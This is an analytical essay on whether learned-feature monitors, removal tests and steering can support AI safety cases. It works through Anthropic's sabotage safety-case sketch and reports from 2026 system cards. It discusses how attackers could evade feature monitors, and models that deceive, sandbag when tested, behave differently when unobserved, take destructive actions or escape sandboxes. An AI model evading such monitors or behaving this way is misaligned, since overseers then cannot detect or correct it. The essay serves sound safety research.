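Suppose the developer wants to detect the behaviour in the five-unit circuit. The behaviour cannot occur without D, but D is always on, so an alarm on D would sound constantly. A is on exactly when the stimulus is present, which so far is exactly when the behaviour occurs. An alarm on A would therefore work perfectly until some new kind of input turned E on and the behaviour occurred while A was off. Missed cases would not appear in the alarm's log. Barez and colleagues count such silent failures among the operational risks of monitors built on features.

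C is as good an alarm as A, although its output affects nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers can successfully train a probe on activity with no causal connection to the model's output. This is a serious objection to using the probe to explain the output, but not to using it as an alarm.

A removal test still has some bearing on an alarm. Let r be the unit's normal resting value, the one it has on harmless inputs. Take an input on which the behaviour occurs, run the model again with the unit held at r, and suppose that the behaviour stops. The unit cannot have been at r in the original run. If it had been, holding it there would have changed nothing, and the behaviour would have occurred again. An alarm that sounds whenever the unit leaves r would therefore have caught this case. (Language models usually choose words partly at random,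 so the second run has to repeat the same random choices.)

An alarm sounds when the unit's activity exceeds some threshold t. The matching test is to cap the activity at t. If capping stops the behaviour, the activity must have exceeded t at some point.

The derivation works only if D is replaced with its resting value. Stopping the behaviour by setting D to zero shows only that D was not already zero, which is true on every input.

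The converse is false, because C leaves its resting value whenever the behaviour occurs, but returning it there does not stop the behaviour. Returning A to its resting value does not stop the behaviour either, because B compensates. So if removing a unit does not change the behaviour, that is no reason to reject the unit as an alarm.

Removing the unit adds evidence for coverage only on inputs that nobody has tested, because on tested inputs a recording already shows whether the unit fired. If the behaviour depends on the unit, an input can evade the alarm only by producing the behaviour some other way. If it does not, anything that cuts the unit off from the stimulus will silence the alarm and leave the behaviour intact, so an attacker can look for prompts that keep C quiet without losing the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor reads may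 construct such inputs. Training can also make a monitor unreliable. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that actively training a model against interpretability methods makes those methods untrustworthy for assurance.

FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give a reason to expect some alarms to be sturdier than others. A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, but deceiving people only when it will not be caught, or inventing plausible excuses, probably requires a consistent internal representation of the truth it is concealing. The team add that suppressing existing representations tends to harm a model's abilities. Both points concern representations that the model uses, so they support an alarm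 on A and B more than one on C. The team concede that a probe can pick out the wrong representation and that researchers know little about how well probes work on unfamiliar inputs.

How much coverage is enough depends on the cost of a miss. Munigety imagined a customer-service system in which GPT-2 Small drafts replies and names the wrong person in 2 per cent of them. Each missed error costs $50 and each false alarm $0.42. Without a monitor, the errors in a thousand replies would cost 20 × $50 = $1,000. Munigety estimated that using the name features as monitors would reduce this to $8.96. That estimate depends on the monitors missing almost no errors, since missing 1 per cent of them would add $10 and more than double the cost.

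Shah and colleagues suggest starting with a monitor that uses little compute, such as a probe, and passing suspicious cases to slower, more reliable monitors. The later monitors can filter out false alarms, but they never receive the cases that the first one missed. The first monitor should therefore have high coverage, even if that lowers its precision.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer collects 300 cases of the behaviour and finds that the alarm caught every one. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

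m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If there are no misses in 300 cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent, because a higher rate would produce no misses less than one time in twenty. The upper bound after n cases with no misses is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. Even a 1 per cent bound may be too loose for a serious harm, since it allows up to 100 missed cases a year if the behaviour occurs 10,000 times a year.

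The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. Three hundred rewordings of one prompt may be closer to one case than to 300. If the developer learned of the cases because the alarm sounded, the record would show no misses however poor the alarm was. Somebody therefore has to find the cases another way, for example by reading a random sample of the model's outputs. The sample may also leave out a whole route, as it would leave out E if the stimulus caused all 300 cases. If 5 per cent of real cases come through E, an alarm on A misses them despite its clean record.

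A monitor can fail on the cases that matter most. FAR.AI's team built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault, and used it to judge whether transcripts were dangerous. It classified nearly all of them correctly, but it labelled every transcript of the same model helping to develop biological weapons as safe. This monitor read text rather than internal activity, but the sampling problem is the same, since 300 ordinary transcripts would probably include no such case.

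Olah (2023) notes in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas a safety claim such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the distribution. Testing a model on a sample of inputs can therefore bound its average behavior, but it cannot support the claim that the model will never lie.

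### A removal

A developer who says the behaviour "cannot happen" after a removal makes a similar worst-case claim. The safety argument needs the behaviour to disappear on every input, including inputs that produce it through pathways that were inactive during the test, but the necessity score is only an average over the test prompts. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that concludes the circuit for deceptive behaviour is gone, although a backup pathway emerged after the removal.

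In the five-unit circuit, the same unit can perform very differently when it is used for an alarm and when it is removed. Suppose the stimulus causes 95 of every 100 cases of the behaviour and E alone causes the other 5. An alarm on several units sounds when any of them is on, and removing units means holding them at zero.

| Unit or group | Cases an alarm catches, of 100 | Harmless inputs that set it off | Cases left after removal, of 100 |
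|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | None | 100 |
| C | 95 | None | 100 |
| D | 100 | All | 0 |
| E | 5 | None | 95 |
| A and B | 95 | None | 5 |
| A, B and E | 100 | None | 0 |

D is useless as an alarm but is the best single target for removal. A and C are good alarms, but removing either one prevents no cases. In every row, removal prevents no more cases than the alarm catches, as the derivation implies. Only the last group works both as an alarm and as a target for removal, and a developer can assemble it only after discovering E.

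The table omits specificity. A unit that every route depends on may well support other abilities too, as seems to be the case for the blocks of neurons that Li and Subramani found in the circuits of all six tasks. If removing it breaks the model, the harmful behaviour disappears only because the model can no longer do much of anything. Removal can also take away something useful for safety. Shah and colleagues expect advanced chat models to have many concepts about how their actions affect users and users' beliefs. Most of these would be benign or useful, and researchers may find it hard to separate them from the malicious ones. Removing the whole set to prevent manipulation might leave the model less able to notice that it has misled someone by accident.

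Some behaviours depend heavily on one direction. Shah and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who projected out a single direction to make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. An attack succeeds if refusal fails on only some harmful prompts, but a safety case that relies on removing a dangerous behaviour requires that behaviour to fail on all of them, so a successful attack can still fall well short of a guarantee. Joshi and colleagues add that changing refusal by intervening at some layer does not show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

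Many removals achieve much less. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. In the model whose direction predicted best, with a score of 0.778, removal reduced these changes by 4.8 percentage points, which is far from showing that the behaviour cannot happen. Removing the directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the weaker one carried statistically significant information about the behaviour. The paper does not propose a general threshold because it compares only three models.

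The developer also has to measure how a removal affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that tells whether a model is handling a true or a false statement. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not the ones that most affected the model's answers, and changing the features that mattered only to the probe mainly changed the probe's reading. A developer who removed such features and then used the same probe to check for deception could get a reassuring reading even though the model behaved as before. Most of this evidence comes from a single case, and choosing features by their activity as well as their alignment with the probe recovered many more of those that mattered to the model's answers.

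### A test by activation

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Shah and colleagues note that a misaligned system could deliberately act as its testers expect an aligned one to act. To check for this, developers can steer the model towards the state it would be in if it believed it was unobserved. If it still behaves well, they count this as evidence that its good behaviour does not depend on being watched.

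A null result, in which a researcher activates a unit and nothing bad happens, is reassuring here only if the activation would have set off the misbehaviour in a model inclined to misbehave. Suppose the stimulus in the five-unit circuit is the absence of observers and the behaviour is sabotage. A researcher looking for a feature that represents "unobserved" may well choose C, which is as selective as A. Forcing C on produces no sabotage, yet the circuit will commit sabotage as soon as the observers leave. Forcing A on would have revealed this, provided D was on. If D represented access to tools and the model had none during the test, forcing A on would also produce no sabotage.

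Let p be the share of steered runs in which steering puts the model into the unobserved state, and q the share of runs in that state in which it would misbehave. If the model misbehaves only in that state, it will misbehave in a share p × q of the test runs. By the same calculation as for the alarm, 300 clean runs bound p × q at about 1 per cent. So q is at most about 2 per cent if p is 0.5, but could be as high as 50 per cent if p is 0.02. If p is 0, as it is for C, the clean runs put no limit on q.

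The developer therefore needs an estimate of p, which researchers could get from a model organism. They would train a model to misbehave only when it appears to be unobserved, then steer it during an obvious test. If it misbehaves nearly as often as it does without steering when it appears to be unobserved, steering produces the right state in that model. Applying the estimate to the model under test assumes that steering works about as well in both models, which may be false because the training may have made the feature unusually strong or easy to find.

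Steering also has to stay within the feature's natural activation range, since a model steered beyond that range may behave well only because it can no longer carry out a plan.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could tell whether a model was being evaluated in all six open-weight models it examined, with a best ROC area above 0.7 in each. Steering along the probes' directions could change how strongly the models' answers expressed awareness of being tested, as scored by another language model. This shows that the directions have a causal effect, but a model might stop mentioning tests while still acting differently in them. In one model, Olmo, the awareness was present before fine-tuning, increased during supervised fine-tuning and then remained stable, while the effects of steering grew at every training stage. A steering strength that suits one version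 of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, and the developer would have to recalibrate the test each time.

### An absence claim

"We found no feature for it" is the most ambitious of the four arguments. Olah suggests that if researchers had a complete set of a model's features, they could enumerate them and in some sense cover all of the model's behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

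In enumerative safety, as Shah and colleagues describe it, researchers would break the model down into all of its features and inspect them for dangerous ones, to justify the claim that the model will remain safe even on inputs unlike those it has seen. This assumes that they can interpret the features accurately and that their method has missed none. Shah and colleagues find the prospect exciting but "extremely ambitious and likely unachievable with current techniques". *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes a harder search, in which a feature whose behaviour is unknown can count against the model and researchers have to examine groups of neurons as well as single ones.

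Barez and colleagues illustrate what happens when the search is incomplete. Suppose that a team reports finding no deception circuit but has examined only 30 per cent of the model's computations. The circuit may be in the other 70 per cent. Bayes' theorem shows how little such a search achieves. Suppose the chance that the model contains a deception circuit was 50 per cent beforehand, that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

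(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

If the team had examined 95 per cent of the computations, the chance of missing the circuit would have fallen to about 5 per cent. Both figures overstate how reliable the search would be, because a real team might examine the circuit and fail to recognise it.

Searching the most suspicious features first helps, but it introduces another error. In a second example from Barez and colleagues, a team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But a feature the team skipped because its label looked harmless could still contribute to deception.

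Olah describes another way a search by label can fail. An image network may have detectors for a dog's snout and fur in one layer and a dog-head detector in the next. A probe could predict the presence of a dog's head from the earlier layer, but no single feature there represents one, so an inspector reading only that layer's labels would not find "dog head". A dangerous concept could likewise be spread over features that each look harmless.

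A list of features can also leave out part of the model. Munigety's fifteen name features accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in the activity they described, while the whole autoencoder accounted for 99.7 per cent. Even a nearly perfect reconstruction would not guarantee a complete list. Barez and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can rebuild a model's activity without capturing how the model computes it, and that a mechanism missing from the autoencoder may still exist in the model. Unit E was silent in every recording, so nothing in those recordings would lead an autoencoder trained on them to learn a feature for it.

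Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of limit to the problem of telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. Looking at them and weighing them will not distinguish them, but a magnet will. Similarly, what researchers can find in a model depends on what they do to it, so recording alone would never reveal E.

Researchers have struggled to describe even small networks completely. Barez and colleagues recount attempts to explain how neural networks learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation, Stander and colleagues argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues then showed that both were incomplete.

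A complete search would still need the premise that the behaviour cannot occur without its own feature. FAR.AI's reflexive "No" may be an exception, since a model could deny being misaligned without representing the denial as a lie.

Barez and colleagues recommend stating what the search covered in the claim itself, as in "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores", and combining the search with behavioural and adversarial tests. Sparse autoencoders may suit this search, since Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that they are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. A method that is good at discovery is more likely to find a dangerous feature, but we can't conclude from this that it has found them all.

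In a large model, a search may find a feature the developer hoped was absent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power seeking, unsafe code and dangerous information. It concludes that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is, but that researchers should at least study when they activate. A model needs some representation of deception to recognise a scam, for example. The developer of such a model cannot argue that the deception feature is absent, but can still argue that it fires whenever the model deceives someone. That argument treats the feature as an alarm, so it needs evidence that the feature does not miss cases of deception.

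## A published safety-case sketch, checked claim by claim

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a future model that might be capable of sabotage. Their authors think none of the three fully succeeds. Sabotage here means damaging the organisation that uses the model, hiding abilities or motives until testing is over, or undermining whatever oversees the model. One sketch relies on learned features. It describes an imaginary developer with imaginary evidence, and assumes that the experiments turn out well. This assumption makes the sketch useful to check, because any gap that remains when every experiment succeeds is a gap in the argument.

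The sketch mainly claims that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor that reads its features, and that it cannot behave differently in tests and in deployment without being caught. The first claim relies on an alarm and the second on a test by activation. Like an absence claim, both assume that the search found the right features.

| Step | Imagined result | Kind of claim | Inputs |
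|---|---|---|---|
| Choose features | Their labels concern sabotage, or they fire when someone makes the model misbehave | Selectivity | Ordinary text; prompted or steered misbehaviour |
| Record them | Some fire in every defection, and none in benign situations | Coverage, and silence elsewhere | Three model organisms |
| Switch them off | The harm stops | Necessity of the group | The same organisms |
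| Learn enough features | The data would reveal even a planted fault | None of the three; completeness of the search | Pretraining data |
| Steer "truth" features | The model acts as if it believed it was, or was not, being tested | Selectivity and sufficiency by activation | Tests with an added statement |
| Play a red-blue game | One team catches every faulty model that another team builds | Coverage of the whole procedure | Newly built model organisms |

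### Features that fire in every defection

The developer trains autoencoders on every layer of the model and looks for suspicious features in two ways. First, a weaker model labels the features, and the developer keeps those whose labels concern topics such as deception and secret agendas. Second, the developer instructs or steers the model to misbehave and notes which features fire. People then pick a few high-concern features, such as "intent to carry out a harmful plan". If one of these fires in deployment, the session ends.

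The second search could mislead because a model that deceives on request may use features for playing a part, which might not fire if it deceived unprompted. The developer therefore tests the features on three model organisms, chosen to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. In the imagined result, some of the features of concern fire every time an organism takes the harmful action (a defection).

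This is evidence of coverage, but how much it covers depends on whether the cases are defections or organisms. If the monitor catches all 300 defections by one organism, the earlier sampling bound puts its miss rate for that organism below about 1 per cent. But there are only three organisms. Even if they were a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong, a monitor that failed on 63 per cent of those ways would still pass all three tests one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05. Anthropic lists the realism of the organisms among the sketch's limitations, because misalignment may arise through mechanisms unlike the ones used to build them.

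One way for the developer to run the test is to learn the features on the base model and check that they detect defections in organisms derived from it. This works only if the features keep their meaning through the later training. The other way is to repeat the whole search on each organism without using any information about how it was trained, which tests the search procedure rather than one set of features. The deployed model then gets a new set from the same procedure, and nobody can measure that set's coverage directly because the deployed model has no known defections. Anthropic adds that a model's representations might also shift during a long conversation, so the model could plan in ways the features no longer detect.

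Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) hold in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe. The sketch sets no acceptable level of risk because Anthropic thought that level would depend on information it did not yet have. Without a set level, a reader can't tell how much coverage would be enough.

### Silence in benign situations

The features must also not fire when nothing is wrong. Under the sketch, if features of concern fire more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Suppose the limit is five false alarms in 100 million sessions. The false-alarm rate then has to be below one in 20 million, and confirming that would take about 60 million benign sessions with no firings.

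Anthropic expects a feature for harmful intent to fire when the model writes about Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. If one session in 10,000 contains a villain's plot, 100 million sessions include 10,000 such sessions. Raising the alarm's threshold would flag fewer of them but also lower coverage. Anthropic suggests that whether a feature is harmful may depend on the circuits it takes part in. If so, a monitor would need more than the feature's activity to distinguish a fictional plot from a real one.

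### Switching the features off

In the next imagined result, deactivating the features of concern prevents the harmful behaviour in all three organisms. This means the features are necessary as a group, since the harm does not occur without them, although Anthropic calls deactivation "sufficient to prevent" it. Anthropic concludes that the features have a causal role in scheming rather than merely accompanying it.

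That is a reasonable conclusion about the group, though some of its features could play no causal role. The sketch does not require the usual controls. If switching off equally active random features also stopped the harm, or if the organisms could no longer plan anything, the result would be weak evidence about scheming. The sketch also does not specify what value replaces each feature's activity.

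The removal test supports the monitor only indirectly, because the monitor never switches anything off, and only if the harm has no other route. A model organism may have fewer routes to harm than a model that went wrong in ordinary training, because its makers trained one fault into it.

### Whether the search missed a feature

The sketch deals with missing features by working out how much data the search needs. The developer estimates how many pretraining examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a specific context. Call this number B. It also estimates how many examples an autoencoder needs before it learns a feature, R. A random fraction f of the pretraining data contains f × B of the backdoor's examples on average, so the autoencoder needs

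f ≥ R / B

Suppose the pretraining data contains 1,000 of the examples (B) and the experiment needs 200 (R). A random fifth of the data contains 200 on average, but it will fall short about half the time. Using 23 per cent of the data lowers the chance of a shortfall to about 1 per cent. If R is 2,000, even all the pretraining data is not enough. Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment might come out this way, or require an impractical number of features.

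The calculation assumes that a deliberate backdoor needs fewer examples than misalignment that arises by accident, so a search able to find the backdoor would also find the misalignment. Anthropic expects this but gives no evidence. A fault that arises in later training may also have no examples in the pretraining data. Even if an autoencoder learned a feature for the backdoor's trigger, such as a particular date, reviewers might not recognise it, because they would have no reason to put a feature labelled "dates in March" on a list of high concern.

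### Making the model believe a statement

For the second claim, the developer opens each test by telling the model either that it is in an unmonitored conversation with a real person or that it is being tested before release. The developer then steers "truth" features, which seem to track whether the model treats a statement as true, until the model acts as if it believes what it was told. In the imagined results, the model scores no higher on tests of ability when it believes it is unmonitored. It never misbehaves in honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and the features of concern are about equally active under both conditions.

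Steering that did nothing would give the same three results, so the developer has to show that the steering produces the belief. The sketch proposes recording where the truth features are active, which tests selectivity. It also proposes checking whether steering them changes behaviour as the belief would, which tests sufficiency by activation. The inputs are well chosen because the developer runs these checks in settings close to the real tests. But the sketch does not propose measuring how often the steering works, which limits what clean runs can show.

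Comparing the scores also requires enough questions. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of the questions but deliberately scores 8 points lower when it believes it is being tested. With 200 questions under each statement, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so it would probably not be statistically significant. With 2,000 questions under each, it almost always would be.

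Anthropic warns that steering may make activity so unusual that the model notices something odd or behaves abnormally. It also concedes that researchers may not find a feature that matches belief closely enough.

### The red-blue game

The last step tests the whole procedure. A red team builds a model organism designed to misbehave undetected, and a blue team tries to catch it. The red team knows the procedure but not the specific features, and must explain how the model's fault could plausibly arise in training. In the imagined result, the blue team always succeeds.

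The red team looks for cases that the monitor would miss, so this is a harder test of coverage than any fixed sample. By Anthropic's account, the safety case ultimately rests on this test, but the rules for winning are unclear. If the red team wins once and the blue team then improves its methods and wins every later round, only the later rounds test the improved methods. Even ten wins in a row would be consistent with a loss rate of up to 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. More rounds would help, but organisms take a lot of work to make and are hard to vary, and the blue team's methods may become tailored to the kinds it has already seen.

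### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the guide to patching, argued in 2025 that no current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligent system. By "highly reliable" he means roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He was criticising an argument he used to accept, that researchers have to look inside a model because a deceptive one can write whatever people want to read but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. He thinks this argument holds tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

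Some of Nanda's reasons are general versions of the gaps in the sketch. Autoencoders miss features, and people misread the ones that are found. Nobody knows what a model is computing, so there is no independent answer to check an explanation against. Models also seem to combine clean structure with a long tail of half-learned rules, and Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part but isn't sure. His strongest point is that proving a model contains no deception circuit is very hard, since nobody knows whether understanding 90 per cent of the model, or even 99.99 per cent, would be enough. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned. That difference makes sense, because a well-tested feature can justify an investigation by firing once, but its failure to fire is reassuring only if coverage is high.

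One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. This would use sufficiency in isolation as a safeguard. Another reader answered that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they address. An autoencoder's reconstruction may also preserve information that its labels don't mention, so a part of the model that researchers think they understand could still contain something dangerous.

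A different reply was that researchers need only know whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. That is easier to answer, but only if coverage stays constant. If deception doubled from 100 cases to 200 while coverage fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the monitor would report 80 cases both times. One commenter with experience in neuroscience doubted that easier recording and intervention would be enough to solve interpretability's problems, since neuroscience has the same fundamental problems and they don't all come from limited access.

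### One signal among several

Nanda still wants to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Probes use little enough compute to act as a first filter, steering could make tests more realistic, and internal evidence could help explain strange behaviour. A layer adds less if it misses the same cases as the others. Suppose one monitor reads a model's text and misses 10 per cent of deceptions, while another reads its features and misses 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, 2 per cent get past both, but if the second misses everything the first misses, 10 per cent do.

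There is some reason to expect the errors to differ. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model organism that uses the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics. When questioned, it convincingly denies having this goal unless the questioner gives a password, so its answers may give a text monitor nothing to find. FAR.AI's team also cite two exercises in which researchers who could see only a model's outputs failed to find a hidden fault. These are good examples of what text can miss, but they don't show that a feature monitor would have done better.

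Nanda worries that a sufficiently capable system could arrange its computations so that researchers' tools can't read them. FAR.AI's team, by contrast, thinks ordinary reinforcement learning puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs. In its own experiments, the team found surprisingly little sign of models learning to evade probes, contrary to what some earlier work suggested. Both could be right, since a model might not learn to hide its computations by accident in ordinary training and yet be able to do so deliberately later.

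### Internal evidence in published assessments

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, contain real versions of several steps in the sketch. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it "experimented with" autoencoder features and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model. One experiment suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. According to the result quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect elsewhere.

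This is a removal test, and it suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depends on those representations. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to assist with misuse in deployment than in tests, or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in deployment. Recording the representations during real attempts at misuse could help tell these apart. If they are as active there as in tests, the second explanation becomes more likely. The suppression also seems to have been incomplete, since thezvi reports that it reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but, by at least some measures, had little effect on its unspoken awareness.

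The same kind of suppression reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model in April 2026.

Anthropic also used features to search for problems during training. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged some using features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested. For Opus 4.7, the system reportedly kept transcripts on which a feature's activity was above its 99th percentile, and people reviewed them in groups. Suppose 20 of 100,000 transcripts contain real deception, and 15 of those are among the 1,000 that pass the threshold. Precision is then 1.5 per cent, which is tolerable for a search, and coverage is 75 per cent.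 But the reviewers never see the other five, so they cannot calculate that coverage or use the search to show that misbehaviour is rare.

The real search was narrower than the one in the sketch, where the imaginary developer covers every layer. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, Anthropic trained the autoencoder on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic then identified causally important features with gradient attributions, which estimate a feature's effect from how the output would respond to a very small change in the feature's activity. The estimate can be zero for a unit like A in the five-unit circuit, because B keeps the output at its maximum.

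Some findings rest on selectivity. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The conclusion about awareness depends on the model's internals, but activity that accompanies reckless actions does not by itself show that the awareness affects them. Using that activity as an alarm would also require knowing how often reckless actions occur without it.

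### What the overall risk conclusions rest on

Anthropic's overall risk conclusions seem to depend mainly on evidence other than internal features. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from misaligned autonomous actions very low but not negligible. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely among its main evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its misalignment argument into eight claims, and none of their headings mentions internal features. Internal evidence could still enter through the alignment assessment, which is one of four grounds for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

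The first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that is true, good behaviour in tests is informative, because a model that tried to hide its misbehaviour would probably fail. The 2024 sketch needs the features because it assumes instead that developers can no longer rule out such capabilities. The report's limitations include the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger, and awareness of being tested more common, than Anthropic believes. Evidence from inside the model would be most valuable on these two points.

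Anthropic changed its conclusion in 2026 because of model behaviour. In July, it assessed the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low. By September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. Anthropic attributes its greater uncertainty to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios as Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test. METR (2026), an outside evaluator that tested the model before release, did not try to assess its alignment.

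OpenAI's announcements of August 2026 also emphasised evidence that does not depend on claims about a unit inside the model. The company described expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested smaller ones and gathered more evidence of alignment.

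The need for such claims may be growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

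Escapes may have fallen from 39 to 3.1 per cent because the newer model respects limits, or because it recognises the test. Suppressing its representations of being tested and rerunning the scenarios would help separate these explanations, provided the suppression also removed unexpressed awareness of the test. If escapes stayed near 3 per cent, the improvement would be more likely to carry over to real use. If they rose towards 21 per cent, Anthropic would also have to check that suppressing unrelated representations equally strongly did not have the same effect.
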